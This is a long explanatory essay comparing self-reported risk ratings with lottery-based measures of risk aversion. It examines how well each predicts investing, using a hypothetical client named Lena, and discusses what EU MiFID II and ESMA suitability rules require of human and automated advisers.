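The opposing view is that people's ratings usefully summarise the risks they remember taking. The psychologists Ruben Arslan and Ralph Hertwig and the economist Gert Wagner tested this in two German surveys, as Morais describes in *How People Know Their Risk Preferences*. The 3,493 respondents answered the general risk question and then wrote down the experiences or behaviour they had been thinking about. They also listed risks they had taken in the past year.

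People mostly mentioned familiar, voluntary risks with consequences they could see, such as moving house, changing jobs, divorcing or investing. They rarely mentioned gambling, and those who had gambled were unusually likely to regret it. If Lena answered this way, her rating may reflect a career change and a previous investment, neither of which resembles a choice between $2.00 and $3.85.

The researchers then gave the explanations to coders, who guessed each writer's rating from the text alone. Their average guesses correlated at 0.27 with the actual ratings, well above the 0.06 to 0.15 that researchers have found between self-reports and behavioural tasks. A few lines about someone's life therefore predicted their rating better than their choices between gambles did. The coders also tended to agree, which suggests that people share an idea of what counts as taking risks.

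This evidence has two problems. First, the respondents wrote their explanations after choosing a number, so some may have looked for memories that justified it. A coder could then guess the number correctly even if those memories had played no part in the answer. Second, the risks people have taken depend on more than their attitude to risk. Someone who started a business after losing their job may have had little choice, and someone who never invested may have had no savings.

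The study therefore shows that self-reports measure something real, but not that they measure something specific to investing. Chapman and colleagues show that self-reports are poor proxies for lottery choices, which is consistent with people basing their self-reports on something else. Both findings are evidence against noise as the main cause of the disagreement. They don't settle which measure an adviser should trust, because that depends on how well each predicts what people do with their savings.

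### Why lottery choices may miss the point

Some of the disagreement could come from people misunderstanding the task. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, had 97 economics students in Bari choose between lotteries, practise for 24 unpaid rounds with real dice, and then choose again. Students who wrote down wrong results while practising with a price list tended to become more risk averse in their final choices. Mistakes had no such effect when students made a single choice from a short menu of lotteries. The sample was small, but the result suggests that apparent caution can be uncertainty about how the list works.

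Inattention is another source of error. Belzil and Jagelka, in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, estimate that ignoring it in a complex but common task biases the median person's measured risk aversion by 50%. The Bari experiment paid an average of about €5, so participants didn't have much reason to concentrate.

Even participants who understand the tasks and pay attention can get different results from different tasks. *A theoretical and experimental appraisal of four risk elicitation methods* (Crosetto and Filippin, 2016) used simulated participants to test how much the tasks distort the answers. As *Eliciting risk attitudes* (Crosetto, 2025) describes, the researchers gave each simulated participant a known risk attitude, had it complete all four tasks, and compared the attitudes they recovered with the ones they had assigned. The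 mechanics of the tasks accounted for some of the differences between real people's results on different tasks, but not all. Repeating a task doesn't remove this kind of error, because the same distortion appears each time.

Price lists may also present the wrong kind of risk. Crosetto reports an experiment in which about 7,000 people, including some 2,500 professional traders, judged how risky assets were from descriptions of their returns. Their judgments followed the probability of losing money more closely than the variance, which is the measure of risk in the Merton rule. The worst result on Holt and Laury's list is a gain of ten cents, so a client who thinks of risk as the chance of a loss might see no risk in either column.

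Nor do investors know the odds, as participants in a lottery task usually do. Crosetto and Filippin tested whether this matters by having people choose between a sure amount and a card from a deck with up to six different values, some of them negative. They varied how much participants knew:

| What participants knew | Possible values | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Deep uncertainty | No | No |
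| Ambiguity | Yes | No |
| Risk | Yes | Yes |

In *Once Upon Risk Aversion*, Filippin explains that lottery tasks may fail because they target the variance of known outcomes, while people outside the laboratory care about missing information or the possibility of losses. Participants took the fewest risks under deep uncertainty and the most when they knew both the values and the probabilities. A lottery with stated odds could therefore make someone look bolder than they would be with shares, whose odds nobody knows.

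The researchers also compared these choices with diaries of everyday risks that the same people had kept months earlier. Only the choices under ambiguity correlated significantly with the diaries. Crosetto cautions that the sample was probably too small to be confident about this pattern. If it holds up, withholding the odds could make lottery measures more useful, although they would then also measure how people react to missing information.

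### Small stakes and impossible portfolios

Lottery measures would have another problem even if they were perfectly reliable. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) that expected-utility theory can't sensibly explain caution over small sums by how people value their total wealth.

An ordinarily cautious person might turn down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, however rich they are. In expected-utility theory, this means the $110 gain adds no more utility than the $100 loss takes away. A dollar at the top of this $210 range is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much to the person as a dollar at the bottom. The same reasoning applies at every level of wealth, so the value of a dollar falls by at least another eleventh for every further $210. When the person is $2,100 richer, an extra dollar is worth less than 40% of what it was at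 the start, and when they are $21,000 richer, it is worth less than a ten-thousandth.

Great wealth would add almost nothing to this person's utility. Rabin calculated that they would refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large. Since hardly anyone is that cautious, people who turn down small gambles must have another reason. Rabin pointed to loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. People also seem to judge each small gamble separately instead of adding it to everything they own.

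The same problem is why Lena's risk aversion came out above 50,000 when the calculation included her €100,000. Leaving a client's wealth out of the calculation produces absurdly risky portfolios instead.

Suppose a client makes six safe choices, slightly more than the average in Holt and Laury's experiment. Choosing A in row 6 and B in row 7 implies a risk aversion between 0.41 and 0.68. With an excess return of 5% and a variance of 0.0324, the Merton rule puts between 0.05 / (0.68 × 0.0324), or 227%, and 0.05 / (0.41 × 0.0324), or 376%, of the client's wealth in stocks. A client with €100,000 would have to borrow between €127,000 and €276,000 to do this. At 376%, a 27% fall in the stock market would wipe out all the client's own money.

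Other results on the list lead to similar advice:

| Safe choices | Implied risk aversion | Stock share under the Merton rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 | 376% to about 1,030% |
| 6 | 0.41 to 0.68 | 227% to 376% |
| 7 | 0.68 to 0.97 | 159% to 227% |
| 8 | 0.97 to 1.37 | 113% to 159% |
| 9 | above 1.37 | below 113% |

The rule recommends less than 100% in stocks only if a client's risk aversion is above 1.54, and only someone who made nine safe choices could have a risk aversion that high. Someone who made eight turned down an extra $1.18 on average to avoid a one in five chance of getting only ten cents, but would still have to borrow to follow the rule. The recommendation also changes a lot from one row to the next, even though many people would switch at a different row if they retook the test.

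A firm could still use the number of safe choices to rank its clients, but only roughly, because the choices are so noisy.

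## Which measure better predicts how people invest?

Lena's adviser could accept two measures that disagree if one of them clearly predicted what clients do with their savings. The Dutch study that applied the ORIV correction to the answers of 4,282 residents is one of the best tests of this, because the researchers could also compare those answers with official records of what people owned. In that study, *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods*, Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023) gave each participant four self-reports and four lottery measures, and related the results to seven kinds of risky or cautious behaviour.

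### Ratings and lotteries against official records

For the self-reports, people rated from 0 to 10 how willing they were to take risks in general, with money, at work and with their health. Three of the lottery measures were price lists. One followed Holt and Laury's design with payoffs 40 times as large, so the risky option paid €154 or €4. Another compared a fixed lottery with a sure amount that rose from row to row, and the third raised a lottery's top prize instead. In the fourth task, people divided €75 between an early payment that was certain and a later one that might never arrive. The researchers paid one participant in five an average of €77.

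Data on five of the seven behaviours came from official registers: the household's savings, whether it held any investments, what share of its financial assets it had invested, whether it had debts other than a mortgage or student loan, and whether the participant was self-employed. Participants reported the other two, social distancing and handwashing during the first Covid lockdown. The analysis adjusted for age, sex, family, income and wealth, and applied the ORIV correction to every measure except the list with the rising top prize, which participants completed only once.

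The table shows the difference, in percentage points, associated with one standard deviation greater willingness to take risk. An asterisk marks differences that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

| Measure | Holds investments | Share invested, among investors | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report: money | 11* | 7* | 9* |
| Self-report: general | 5* | 6* | 8* |
| Self-report: work | 2 | 4* | 12* |
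| Self-report: health | 1 | 2* | 6* |
| Price list, changing odds | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Price list, rising sure amount | 2 | 6* | 2 |
| Price list, rising top prize | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dividing money between dates | 1 | 0 | 2* |

Each self-report was significantly related to at least six of the seven behaviours, and each lottery measure to at most three. About 30% of households held investments, so the 11-point difference for the financial rating means that roughly 41% did among people who rated themselves one standard deviation bolder than average. The 95% interval for that difference is about 9 to 13 points, compared with about −2 to 6 for the Holt and Laury list, so imprecision alone doesn't explain the gap. Only one of the 16 comparisons between the four lottery measures and four financial behaviours was significant, about as many as chance would produce.

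That one result is still interesting for advisers because it concerns how much of their money investors put at risk. Among the 1,302 people whose households had investments, the list with the rising sure amount predicted this nearly as well as the financial rating. None of the other lists did, so a firm would want to see the result repeated before relying on it.

The self-reports are also far from precise. By the same estimate, about 19% of people one standard deviation more cautious than average still held investments, and most people with bold ratings held none. The registers also combined stocks with bonds, so a household that owned only government bonds counted as an investor. A firm that asks its question only once can expect a weaker relationship between answers and investing than the corrected figures suggest.

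It would also need to compare clients with the right group. Lena's financial rating of 5 is more than one standard deviation above the average in Germany, but only 0.3 above the average in the first Dutch survey (4.29, with a standard deviation of 2.45). The Dutch researchers deliberately invited many self-employed people, who tend to rate themselves as more willing to take risks, and only about 12% of those invited completed both surveys.

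Confusion may partly explain why the lotteries predicted investment poorly. Bokern and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 1,114 people who had made no detectable mistakes and gave the instructions full marks for clarity. In this group, the increase in the chance of holding investments associated with each standard deviation on the Holt and Laury list rose to 10 points, close to the 13 points for the financial self-report. However, the estimate for the list was imprecise, and the controls listed for this analysis leave out income and wealth, which could account for some of the rise. Predictions of the other behaviours improved little. Not all of a robo-adviser's clients will understand every row of the list, so confusion would remain a problem in practice.

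### Why other studies found less

In an earlier Dutch experiment with 1,122 people, which Bokern and colleagues review, neither self-reports nor lottery measures significantly predicted any of six behaviours, including savings, risky investments and self-employment. But each participant completed only one of five types of measure, leaving about 220 people for each. If the true correlation between a measure and a behaviour were 0.1, a test on that many people would detect it only about one time in three. The researchers also reduced the ratings to two categories, above 5 or not, which discarded much of the information. The experiment is a good reason to doubt that any measure predicts behaviour strongly, but it could easily have missed the modest relationships found in the later, larger study.

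Results elsewhere were mixed. The same review covers a British sample of 661 people, in which no measure was significantly related to more than two of eight behaviours, and a rural Thai sample of 760, in which no measure was significantly related to more than three of eleven. Both samples were much smaller than the later Dutch one, and both studies used self-reported behaviour.

In the largest study in the review, 11,418 Swedish twins rated their willingness to take risks and answered hypothetical lottery questions. In one question, they chose between a secure salary for life and an even chance of doubling it or ending up with less. These measures were strongly related to most of the five behaviours the study covered, and considerably more so after correcting for measurement error. Twins who were one standard deviation more willing to take risks on the salary question were about 10 percentage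 points more likely to have started a business, and the difference was about the same for the self-ratings.

Lottery questions can therefore predict major decisions, even without payment. The salary question may have worked because people could picture what was at stake, whereas a price list offers an unfamiliar choice over a small sum. Bokern and colleagues also suggest that their stakes, which reached €186, may have been too small, but add that moderate payments seem to make little difference to how people behave in such tasks, so raising the prizes might not help.

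### Which came first, the investing or the rating?

The main objection to the Dutch result is that people may call themselves risk-takers because they already invest. The registers recorded what households owned on 1 January 2020, and participants rated themselves the following May and June. The German surveys of people's explanations showed that many think of risks they have already taken when they choose a number, and a rating based partly on memories of buying shares will be related to owning them.

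The financial question best predicted investing, the work question best predicted self-employment, and the health question best predicted social distancing. This pattern counts against the idea that the ratings reflect only a general self-image or other confounding factors. But we would also expect it if people answered each question by recalling what they had done in that part of life.

Investing can also change a person's attitude to risk. Malmendier (2021), in *Experience Effects in Finance*, reviews evidence that past experiences have lasting effects on beliefs and risk-taking, with recent ones mattering more. Someone who did well in shares may become more comfortable with risk than someone who lost money. The relationship between the rating and investing would then be real, but the rating would partly be a result of investing rather than its cause.

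For an adviser, the objection matters most with new investors. A rating that summarises past investing can still help predict what an experienced client will do next, but the adviser can usually see that client's holdings, so the rating is useful only if it adds information to them. A client who has never invested has no past investments for the rating to summarise, so such a rating would be of little help.

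Researchers could answer the objection by questioning people who have never invested and following them for several years. To study selling, they could question investors in a calm market, wait for a fall, and compare people who started with similar wealth and the same stock share. If those with lower ratings sold more, their earlier holdings couldn't explain the difference. Researchers could also study a reform that makes everyone choose investments at once. In 2000, almost all Swedish adults had to choose how to invest part of their pension. The twin study used those choices, but its participants answered questions about risk attitudes only eight to ten years later.

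*Improving Investment Decisions with Simulated Experience* (Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger, 2015) reports a much smaller experiment that did measure risk attitudes before the investment choice. In a Zurich laboratory, 105 students rated their willingness to take risks, both in general and in financial matters, completed two lottery lists, and then chose an investment with real money. Only about a quarter had ever owned financial products, so most could not have based their ratings on past investing. Each extra point on the ten-point financial rating multiplied the odds of choosing a riskier product by about 1.7. The general rating added nothing to the prediction beyond the financial one.

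One of the lotteries also predicted the students' choices. It offered an even chance of gaining 10% or losing an amount that grew from row to row, and students who accepted larger possible losses chose riskier products. The other lottery, which involved no losses, did not significantly predict their choices. The experiment supports asking about money and suggests that a lottery with losses may be more useful to an adviser than one without them. But students spent about an hour in a laboratory with a stake of 20 Swiss francs, so the results may not apply to people with a pension at risk in a falling market.

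### When attitudes change in a crisis

*Time varying risk aversion* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2018) combined repeated surveys of an Italian bank's clients with data on their portfolios. After the 2008 financial crisis, clients were considerably more risk averse on both a qualitative and a quantitative measure, and those whose risk aversion had increased sold more stock.

Following the same people over time has a major advantage over comparing investors with non-investors, because stable traits such as lifelong caution or wealth can't on their own explain a link between changes in attitude and selling. It remains uncertain whether the change in attitude leads to the selling or the reverse, since people who sold in a panic may afterwards describe themselves as cautious to make sense of what they did.

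Changes in wealth and expected income did not explain the rise in risk aversion. In a 2015 version of the paper, Guiso and colleagues reported the rise even among investors who had lost nothing and were unlikely to have suffered a fall in lifetime income. They suspected fear and tested the idea in a laboratory. In the 2013 version, they report that people who had watched a horror film valued a gamble 27% less than people who had not. If those who had not seen the film considered the gamble as good as a guaranteed €50, those who had seen it would have settled for €36.50.

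The film did not affect the odds or anyone's finances, so a frightening experience can evidently change how people respond to risk. Some changes in a client's answers may therefore be more than noise, and an answer given in a calm market may be a poor guide to what the client will do in a crash.

An adviser who acts on the new answer also risks selling just before a recovery. Suppose Lena has €77,000 of her €100,000 in stocks and the market falls by 40%, leaving her portfolio worth €69,200. She is frightened and answers the questionnaire again, and the firm moves her to 31% in stocks by selling about €24,700 worth. If the market then recovers fully, she misses about €16,500 in gains. If it keeps falling, the sale limits her losses. Her new answer measures how she feels, but the firm can't use it to predict what the market will do or how long she will feel that way.

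### What an account reveals

An agent with access to Lena's account can also look at what she has held, bought and sold as a third signal, alongside self-reports and lottery choices. These records involve her own money, usually in much larger amounts than an experiment could offer, and may cover several years and at least one market fall. They might show that she kept her stocks through a 30% loss, whereas on a questionnaire she could only predict what she would do.

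Investment choices also seem to reflect lasting differences between people. In *Is Financial Risk-taking Behavior Genetically Transmitted?*, Cesarini, Johannesson and colleagues inferred the risk preferences of almost 30,000 Swedish twins from their choices in the pension reform. The results suggest that genetic differences are an important source of variation in financial risk-taking, which would be surprising if the choices were mostly accidental.

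However, the share of a portfolio held in stocks depends on much more than willingness to take risk. In *Twin Picks*, another study of Swedish twins, Calvet and Sodini (2013) found that people with more financial wealth and greater earning power held a larger share of risky assets. Spending commitments and an accustomed standard of living tended to reduce the share. Several of these factors concern capacity for loss, so an agent that infers a client's attitude to risk directly from the account would mix up willingness and capacity.

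An agent can also mistake inaction for a choice. Suppose a client puts half her money in stocks and half in cash, and never trades again. If stocks double in value, they make up 67% of the portfolio. An agent using the Merton rule in reverse, with the same return and variance as in Lena's case, would conclude that her risk aversion had fallen from 3.1 to 2.3, even though she may just not have logged in.

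The original portfolio may not have been her choice either. Her employer may have enrolled her in a default fund, or a previous adviser may have chosen how much to put in stocks. An agent that treats the portfolio as evidence of her attitude to risk will copy that earlier decision. If the agent itself chose the portfolio, a client it wrongly classed as cautious will hold few stocks, which will then seem to confirm the classification.

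An app's design can also affect choices, since people often divide their money equally among the options they see. Lejarraga, Ranganathan and Wulff (2024), in *Can simulated experience be harnessed to help people make investment decisions?*, had participants divide money between a stock and a safe deposit with a slider that started in the middle. Average allocations were close to half, even when the researchers removed the starting position, which suggests that many people chose an equal split deliberately. A client who splits money equally would have 50% in stocks if the app showed one stock fund and one bond fund, but 67% if it showed two stock funds and one bond fund.

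Participants also reacted to recent gains and losses. After a gain they were 1.7 times as likely to increase their investment in the stock as to reduce it, and after a loss they were 1.2 times as likely to reduce it as to increase it. An app that reports every price movement gives clients more occasions to react, so some of what looks like a client's attitude to risk could be a response to notifications.

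An agent can reduce some of these distortions by giving more weight to decisions the client actively made, such as a sale she started herself, than to holdings she never touched. It should still account for what the market had just done, what the app had shown her and whether she needed the money, since a sale to pay for a new roof is poor evidence of fear.

### Letting clients sample the returns first

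Some researchers would rather improve the investment decision than keep refining questions about attitude to risk. A client may avoid stocks because she greatly overestimates the chance of losing money. Simulated experience is meant to correct this by letting her repeatedly draw possible returns before she chooses, so she gets a sense of how often good and bad years occur.

*The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays on One's Investment Risk Appetite* (Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley, 2013) compared numerical descriptions, sampling, graphs and a "risk tool" that combined them. People who used the tool put more money into the risky fund and felt better informed and more confident.

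Bradbury and colleagues tested whether sampling possible returns changes the same person's decision. Students in Zurich read a description of a stock index, then chose among a guaranteed return, the index itself, and three products in between with different levels of protection against losses. They then drew 130 random yearly returns and chose again. 35% moved to a riskier product and 16% to a safer one. Their median estimate of the chance of a loss fell from 35% to 25%, close to the true 23%, and they were not significantly less satisfied with their results.

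About half the students changed products after sampling. When another group sampled first and read the description afterwards, 44% changed, with no clear tendency towards more or less risk. In two further versions, about a third changed regardless of the order. Much of the switching was therefore ordinary inconsistency between two choices, and the effect of sampling was to shift students towards riskier products.

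Sampling also weakened the link between the students' earlier answers and their choices. After the simulation, each extra point on the financial rating multiplied the odds of choosing a riskier product by only about 1.15, and the effect was no longer significant. The lottery with losses also became a much weaker predictor. Perhaps both measures had partly reflected how dangerous students thought stocks were, and the simulation changed those beliefs. If so, an adviser should explain the risks before asking how much risk a client wants.

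Later experiments make simulators look less promising. Lejarraga and colleagues ran four online studies with 3,804 people and found no systematic effect of simulators on risk-taking. In the first study, people who used the risk tool invested 53% in the stock, compared with 51% for those who read a description and 52% for those who received neither. The tool also didn't make people feel better informed or more confident. Unlike people in the earlier experiments, participants made repeated decisions with feedback and saw quarterly returns. Feedback can't fully explain the different results, though, because participants' first allocations showed no difference either.

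A simulator can also fail to show clients the most important risk, a rare but large loss. In the second study, the stock had a 2% chance in each period of losing around 70% of its value. A client who samples 20 single periods has a 67% chance of never seeing that loss. People in the study invested most cautiously when they were given a written description.

When sampling changes a decision, the effect may not last. In *How Persistent are the Effects of Experience Sampling on Investor Behavior?*, Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2017) let participants adjust their investments over several trading days. The simulation affected their first choice, but the researchers found no persistent difference in risk-taking. A firm might still use a simulator to check that clients understand a portfolio, but there is little reason yet to treat the portfolio they then choose as a better measure of their attitude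 to risk, especially since none of these experiments followed people's real savings through a crash.

### Predicting a mistake

Even if a measure predicted investment behaviour perfectly, an adviser would need more than that measure to decide what to recommend. A client who thinks stocks lose money in 35 years out of 100, when the true figure is 23, may keep everything in a savings account. A measure that predicts this choice has high predictive validity, but an adviser who followed it would recommend the portfolio the client would have chosen because of her false belief.

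Bradbury and colleagues asked whether the riskier choices in their experiment were better, but they had no independent standard for the right amount of risk. They instead tested whether participants understood the odds and were satisfied with the outcome. Both checks are useful, but satisfaction after one random draw depends a good deal on luck.

Predicting a client's behaviour can matter for her welfare even when the behaviour is a mistake. Suppose an agent learns from Lena's account that she is likely to sell everything after a 40% fall. With 77% in stocks, she would lock in a large loss and miss any recovery, while with 31% she would lose much less and might be calm enough to stay invested. The agent could recommend the lower share for that reason, or keep the higher one and help her prepare for a crash. The right choice depends on whether selling is what Lena would want on reflection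 or something she would regret a year later, which the agent can't tell from the forecast alone.

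## What do suitability rules require when a client's answers are unreliable?

When an EU firm advises Lena, the law governs how it asks about her attitude to risk and what it does with her answers, so the firm can't choose a measure purely by how well that measure predicts investing. The main law is MiFID II, the EU's directive on markets in financial instruments. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016) fills in the details, and ESMA's guidelines explain how firms should apply both. Supervisors and firms must "make every effort" to comply with the guidelines, although a national supervisor can depart from them if it gives reasons.

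### What the firm must know

Article 25(2) of MiFID II requires firms that give investment advice or manage portfolios to obtain the necessary information about a client's knowledge and experience, financial situation (including the ability to bear losses) and investment objectives (including risk tolerance). Their recommendations must be "in accordance with his risk tolerance and ability to bear losses".

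Article 54 of the Delegated Regulation applies this to each transaction. The firm needs a reasonable basis for concluding that the trade meets Lena's objectives, that she can bear the financial risk, and that she knows enough to understand that risk. Where relevant, it must ask about her income, assets, regular commitments and risk preferences, as well as how long she wants to hold the investment and what it is for.

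If the firm doesn't get the information it needs, it must not recommend anything. So a robo-adviser can't put clients who skip the risk questions into a medium-risk portfolio by default. The firm also must not recommend or trade if nothing it offers suits the client.

A firm that advises a retail client must give her a written statement before the transaction explaining how the advice fits her attitude to risk and capacity for loss. An adviser who recommends 77% in stocks would have to justify that share in writing to Lena, who made seven safe choices out of ten.

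### Where the duty stops

Firms must assess suitability only when they give advice or make investment decisions on a client's behalf (portfolio management). For other services, such as carrying out a client's order for a complex product, they must assess appropriateness, a narrower test of whether the client has the knowledge and experience to understand the risks (ESMA, *MiFID II supervisory briefing on appropriateness*, 2019). Execution-only dealing, in which a firm just carries out orders for simple products, requires neither test.

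| Service | What the firm must ask about | If information is missing or the product doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Advice or portfolio management | Knowledge and experience, finances, objectives, risk tolerance | The firm must not recommend the product or trade in it |
| Other services with an appropriateness test | Knowledge and experience | The firm warns the client, who can ask to go ahead anyway |
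| Execution-only dealing | Nothing for these tests | The firm warns beforehand that it makes no assessment |

Execution-only dealing is limited to products such as listed shares, ordinary bonds and most standard investment funds. The client must take the initiative, and the firm generally can't lend her money for the purchase. Lena could put her whole €100,000 into shares this way without anyone asking how she feels about losses. She could also buy a complex product after an appropriateness test that didn't cover her willingness to take risk.

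Someone who asks a general chatbot for advice may have no suitability protection. In 2025, ESMA warned retail investors about relying on public AI tools, which no financial supervisor has authorised to give investment advice.

### What the law means by reliable information

Under Article 54(7) of the Delegated Regulation, firms must take reasonable steps to ensure that clients' information is reliable. At a minimum, they must do the following:

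- make clients aware that accurate and up-to-date answers matter
- use tools that are fit for purpose, and identify and actively mitigate their limitations
- ask questions that clients are likely to understand and that accurately capture their objectives and needs
- take steps, as appropriate, to check that the information is consistent, for example by looking for obvious inaccuracies

In suitability rules, "reliable" means accurate and up to date, whereas psychologists use the word for scores with little random error. Lena could answer honestly and carefully today and still give a different number next month. A firm that checks her form for false, outdated or contradictory answers won't discover this, because nothing on the form looks wrong.

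The Delegated Regulation and ESMA's guidelines don't set a minimum reliability in the psychological sense, require firms to retest clients, or name a preferred measure of risk tolerance. They neither require nor forbid measuring it with lottery choices.

Firms also have a defence under Article 55(3), which lets them rely on what a client tells them unless they know, or ought to know, that it is "manifestly out of date, inaccurate or incomplete". A rating of 5 out of 10 isn't manifestly wrong, so a firm could argue that ordinary noise in Lena's answer is not its responsibility.

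That argument is weaker when the noise comes from a tool the firm chose. Suppose a robo-adviser uses a single ten-row price list to decide how much of a client's portfolio to hold in stocks. If the firm ignored the evidence of how noisy such lists are, it would find it hard to show that it had identified and mitigated the tool's limitations. It could mitigate them by asking more questions, repeating the measure, or making the portfolio depend less on a single answer.

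Firms may collect less information when they offer a simpler service, but ESMA says this doesn't lower the standard of suitability. A robo-adviser that sells only diversified funds may therefore need to ask fewer questions about a client's knowledge of derivatives, but it still needs a sound basis for deciding how much she should hold in stocks.

### Why ESMA distrusts self-assessment

ESMA tells firms to collect reliable information "without unduly relying on clients' self-assessment", and to balance that self-assessment with objective criteria. For example, a firm can set a multiple-choice question about a product instead of asking the client whether she understands it. It can ask about her income and debts rather than whether she has enough money to invest, and how large a loss she would accept over a given period rather than whether she feels comfortable with risk.

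The guidelines go further on risk tolerance and advise firms to avoid self-assessment. They suggest asking what the client would choose under uncertainty, and using concrete figures or graphs when asking how she would react to a fall in her portfolio. Taken literally, this advice favours something closer to a lottery measure over Lena's 0 to 10 rating.

However, self-reports have generally been more reliable than lottery measures and better at predicting how people invest. The guidelines cite no studies of how well either kind of question works.

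ESMA's advice makes the most sense for knowledge, because a quiz can show when a client wrongly believes she understands a product. A firm has no correct answer against which to check how comfortable she is with losses. A comfort rating of 5 may mean different things to different people, and asking about a specific loss largely avoids that problem. However, "I would accept a 20% loss" is still a self-report, and clients who have never lived through such a loss may find the question hard to answer.

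The firm also has to convert the answer into a portfolio. Suppose Lena says she could accept losing €20,000 of her €100,000 in a year, and the firm treats bonds and cash as safe. The stock share then depends on how bad a year the firm plans for:

| Bad year the firm plans for | Fall in stocks | Stock share that limits the loss to €20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A severe crash | 40% | 50% |
| A smaller crash | 30% | 67% |
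| A year as bad as the worst one in twenty | about 25% | 81% |

The last row uses the 5% return and 18% volatility from the Merton example, assumes that returns follow a bell curve, and ignores interest on the safe part. A one-in-twenty bad year then returns 5% − 1.645 × 18%, or about −25%. The guidelines don't tell firms which scenario to use, so the same answer could justify putting anywhere from half to about four fifths of Lena's money in stocks. One advantage over the 0 to 10 scale is that the firm has to state its assumption, so a supervisor can challenge it.

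A firm could reasonably keep the financial rating as one of several questions, alongside questions about losses. Using the rating alone would go against ESMA's advice, even if the rating predicted clients' behaviour well.

### Designing the questionnaire

ESMA advises firms against using a single question to collect information on several items, particularly about risk tolerance. SOEP's question does this by covering several areas of life at once, so a firm that wanted to use the financial item should ask it separately. Asking several separate questions about investment risk is compatible with ESMA's guidelines and should also make the combined score more reliable.

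A questionnaire's layout should not steer clients towards an answer, as a slider that starts in the middle might. Questionnaires should generally not let clients skip questions. Requiring answers prevents missing information, but it could encourage clients with no clear view to give an uninformative answer by picking the middle of the scale.

Firms should assess whether clients understand how risk relates to return, using examples of the losses and gains that different levels of risk could produce. They should also think carefully about the order of the questions. Bradbury and colleagues' results are a reason to put these examples before any question about risk tolerance.

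ESMA considers tools that classify clients broadly unfit for purpose. This could lead a firm to add risk classes, but a noisy measure can't reliably sort clients into many. With a reliability of 0.61 and the Dutch survey's standard deviation of 2.45 for financial ratings, a rating is typically off by about 1.5 points (2.45 × √0.39). A firm with eleven portfolios, one for each point from 0 to 10, would put many clients in the wrong one by chance. It would do better to improve the measure first, or to distinguish clients by their finances and goals, which it can check more easily.

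### When a client's answers conflict

ESMA expects firms to look at a client's information as a whole and contact her to resolve any material inconsistency. One of its examples is a client with a cautious risk profile and ambitious investment goals. Online questionnaires can alert clients to answers that appear inconsistent and suggest they reconsider, or flag the answers for staff to follow up.

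If Lena's firm has both her self-report and her lottery choices, the difference is clearly material, since one measure would put €77,000 in stocks and the other €31,000. The firm should discuss the difference with her instead of quietly using the score it prefers. But if it had asked only for her self-report, it would have had no contradiction to resolve. The rules can therefore give a firm a reason not to take a second measure, although it still needs a reasonable basis for its recommendation however little it asks.

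Talking to Lena may not settle the matter, because she could sincerely confirm that she is willing to take risks with money and that she would make the same lottery choices again. The guidelines don't cover that case. For couples and other groups whose members differ significantly, they say the firm should go by the least knowledge, the weakest finances and the most conservative objectives among the members, or have a policy of declining to serve such groups. ESMA thinks averaging the members' knowledge and competence would probably breach the duty to act in clients' best interests.

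By analogy, the firm might give Lena the lower stock share, but her case differs from a couple's. An average can leave one member of a couple with more risk than that person can accept or understand, whereas Lena's two scores are uncertain readings of one person's attitude. In the earlier example, where each measure divides 900 clients into three equal classes, always choosing the more cautious reading would also put 488 clients in the cautious class and only 112 in the bold one. Most clients would get a cautious portfolio, largely because the firm had measured them twice.

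Account records can add a third conflicting signal. Firms must consider a client's current portfolio, and ESMA expects them to know each investment the client holds with them. But when firms use past transactions to fill in answers about the client's experience, they should use only objective, relevant and reliable data and let the client correct the result. The same safeguards would make sense for an agent that infers Lena's attitude to risk from her trades, since it may not know that she sold an investment to pay for a new roof.

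The firm must also keep records of how it interpreted her information when it set her risk profile. If she complains after a crash, the firm should be able to show which score it relied on and why.

### When the answers change

Firms that manage a client's money or advise her on an ongoing basis have to keep her information up to date. Under the Delegated Regulation, firms that provide periodic suitability assessments must do so at least once a year, and more often for some risk profiles and products. ESMA adds that clients with access to riskier products probably need more frequent updates, and that events such as retirement may call for an update. The firm should tell the client whenever new answers change her profile.

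Noise alone will produce many such changes. In the earlier example with three risk classes, 43% of clients moved to a different class when they repeated a self-report after six months. The rules include no method for distinguishing clients who have changed their minds from those whose answers varied by chance.

ESMA recommends checking for profiles that change too often or just before a recommended investment. It is concerned that a firm might encourage clients to change their answers to make an unsuitable product appear suitable. The same check could reveal clients whose answers fluctuate at random, although it would probably miss those who answer only once a year.

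A firm that switches a retail client's investments must be able to show that the benefits exceed the costs, so a new profile doesn't automatically justify a new portfolio. Suppose again that Lena becomes frightened after a 40% fall, and the firm considers selling about €24,700 of her stocks. ESMA lists a closer fit with the client's risk objectives among the possible benefits of a switch, so if the firm accepts Lena's new answer as accurate, that answer becomes much of the justification for selling. If the answer mostly reflects temporary fear, that benefit may disappear, but she still pays the trading costs and could miss a recovery.

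### When software does the assessment

Under Article 54(1) of the Delegated Regulation, the firm providing the service must assess suitability, and using an electronic system does not reduce that responsibility. A robo-adviser also can't pass the responsibility to Lena with a disclaimer, such as a box she ticks to confirm that 77% in stocks is right for her. ESMA warns firms against requiring clients to confirm that an investment is suitable.

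Robo-advice providers should explain to clients how much humans are involved and how to reach one, and make clear that clients' answers directly affect investment decisions. They should also say whether the questionnaire is their only source of information about the client, and how and when they will update that information.

For automated tools, ESMA expects firms to document the purpose and design of their algorithms, keep test plans and results, control changes, and monitor the advice. A firm that finds an error likely to produce unsuitable advice may have to suspend the service. Staff who define the tools should understand the rationale, risks and rules behind the algorithms, and be able to review the advice.

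A firm whose robo-adviser uses fixed rules can meet these expectations fairly directly. It can document that a certain score leads to 50% in stocks and test every possible combination of answers. A language-model adviser has no such rule, and clients can describe themselves in endless ways. Its firm can still test a large sample of client descriptions and record which version of the model produced each answer, but it is harder to explain why the model recommended a particular percentage in stocks. The guidelines also call for a consistent assessment however the firm collects its information, which should apply when one client answers in a chat and another fills in a form.

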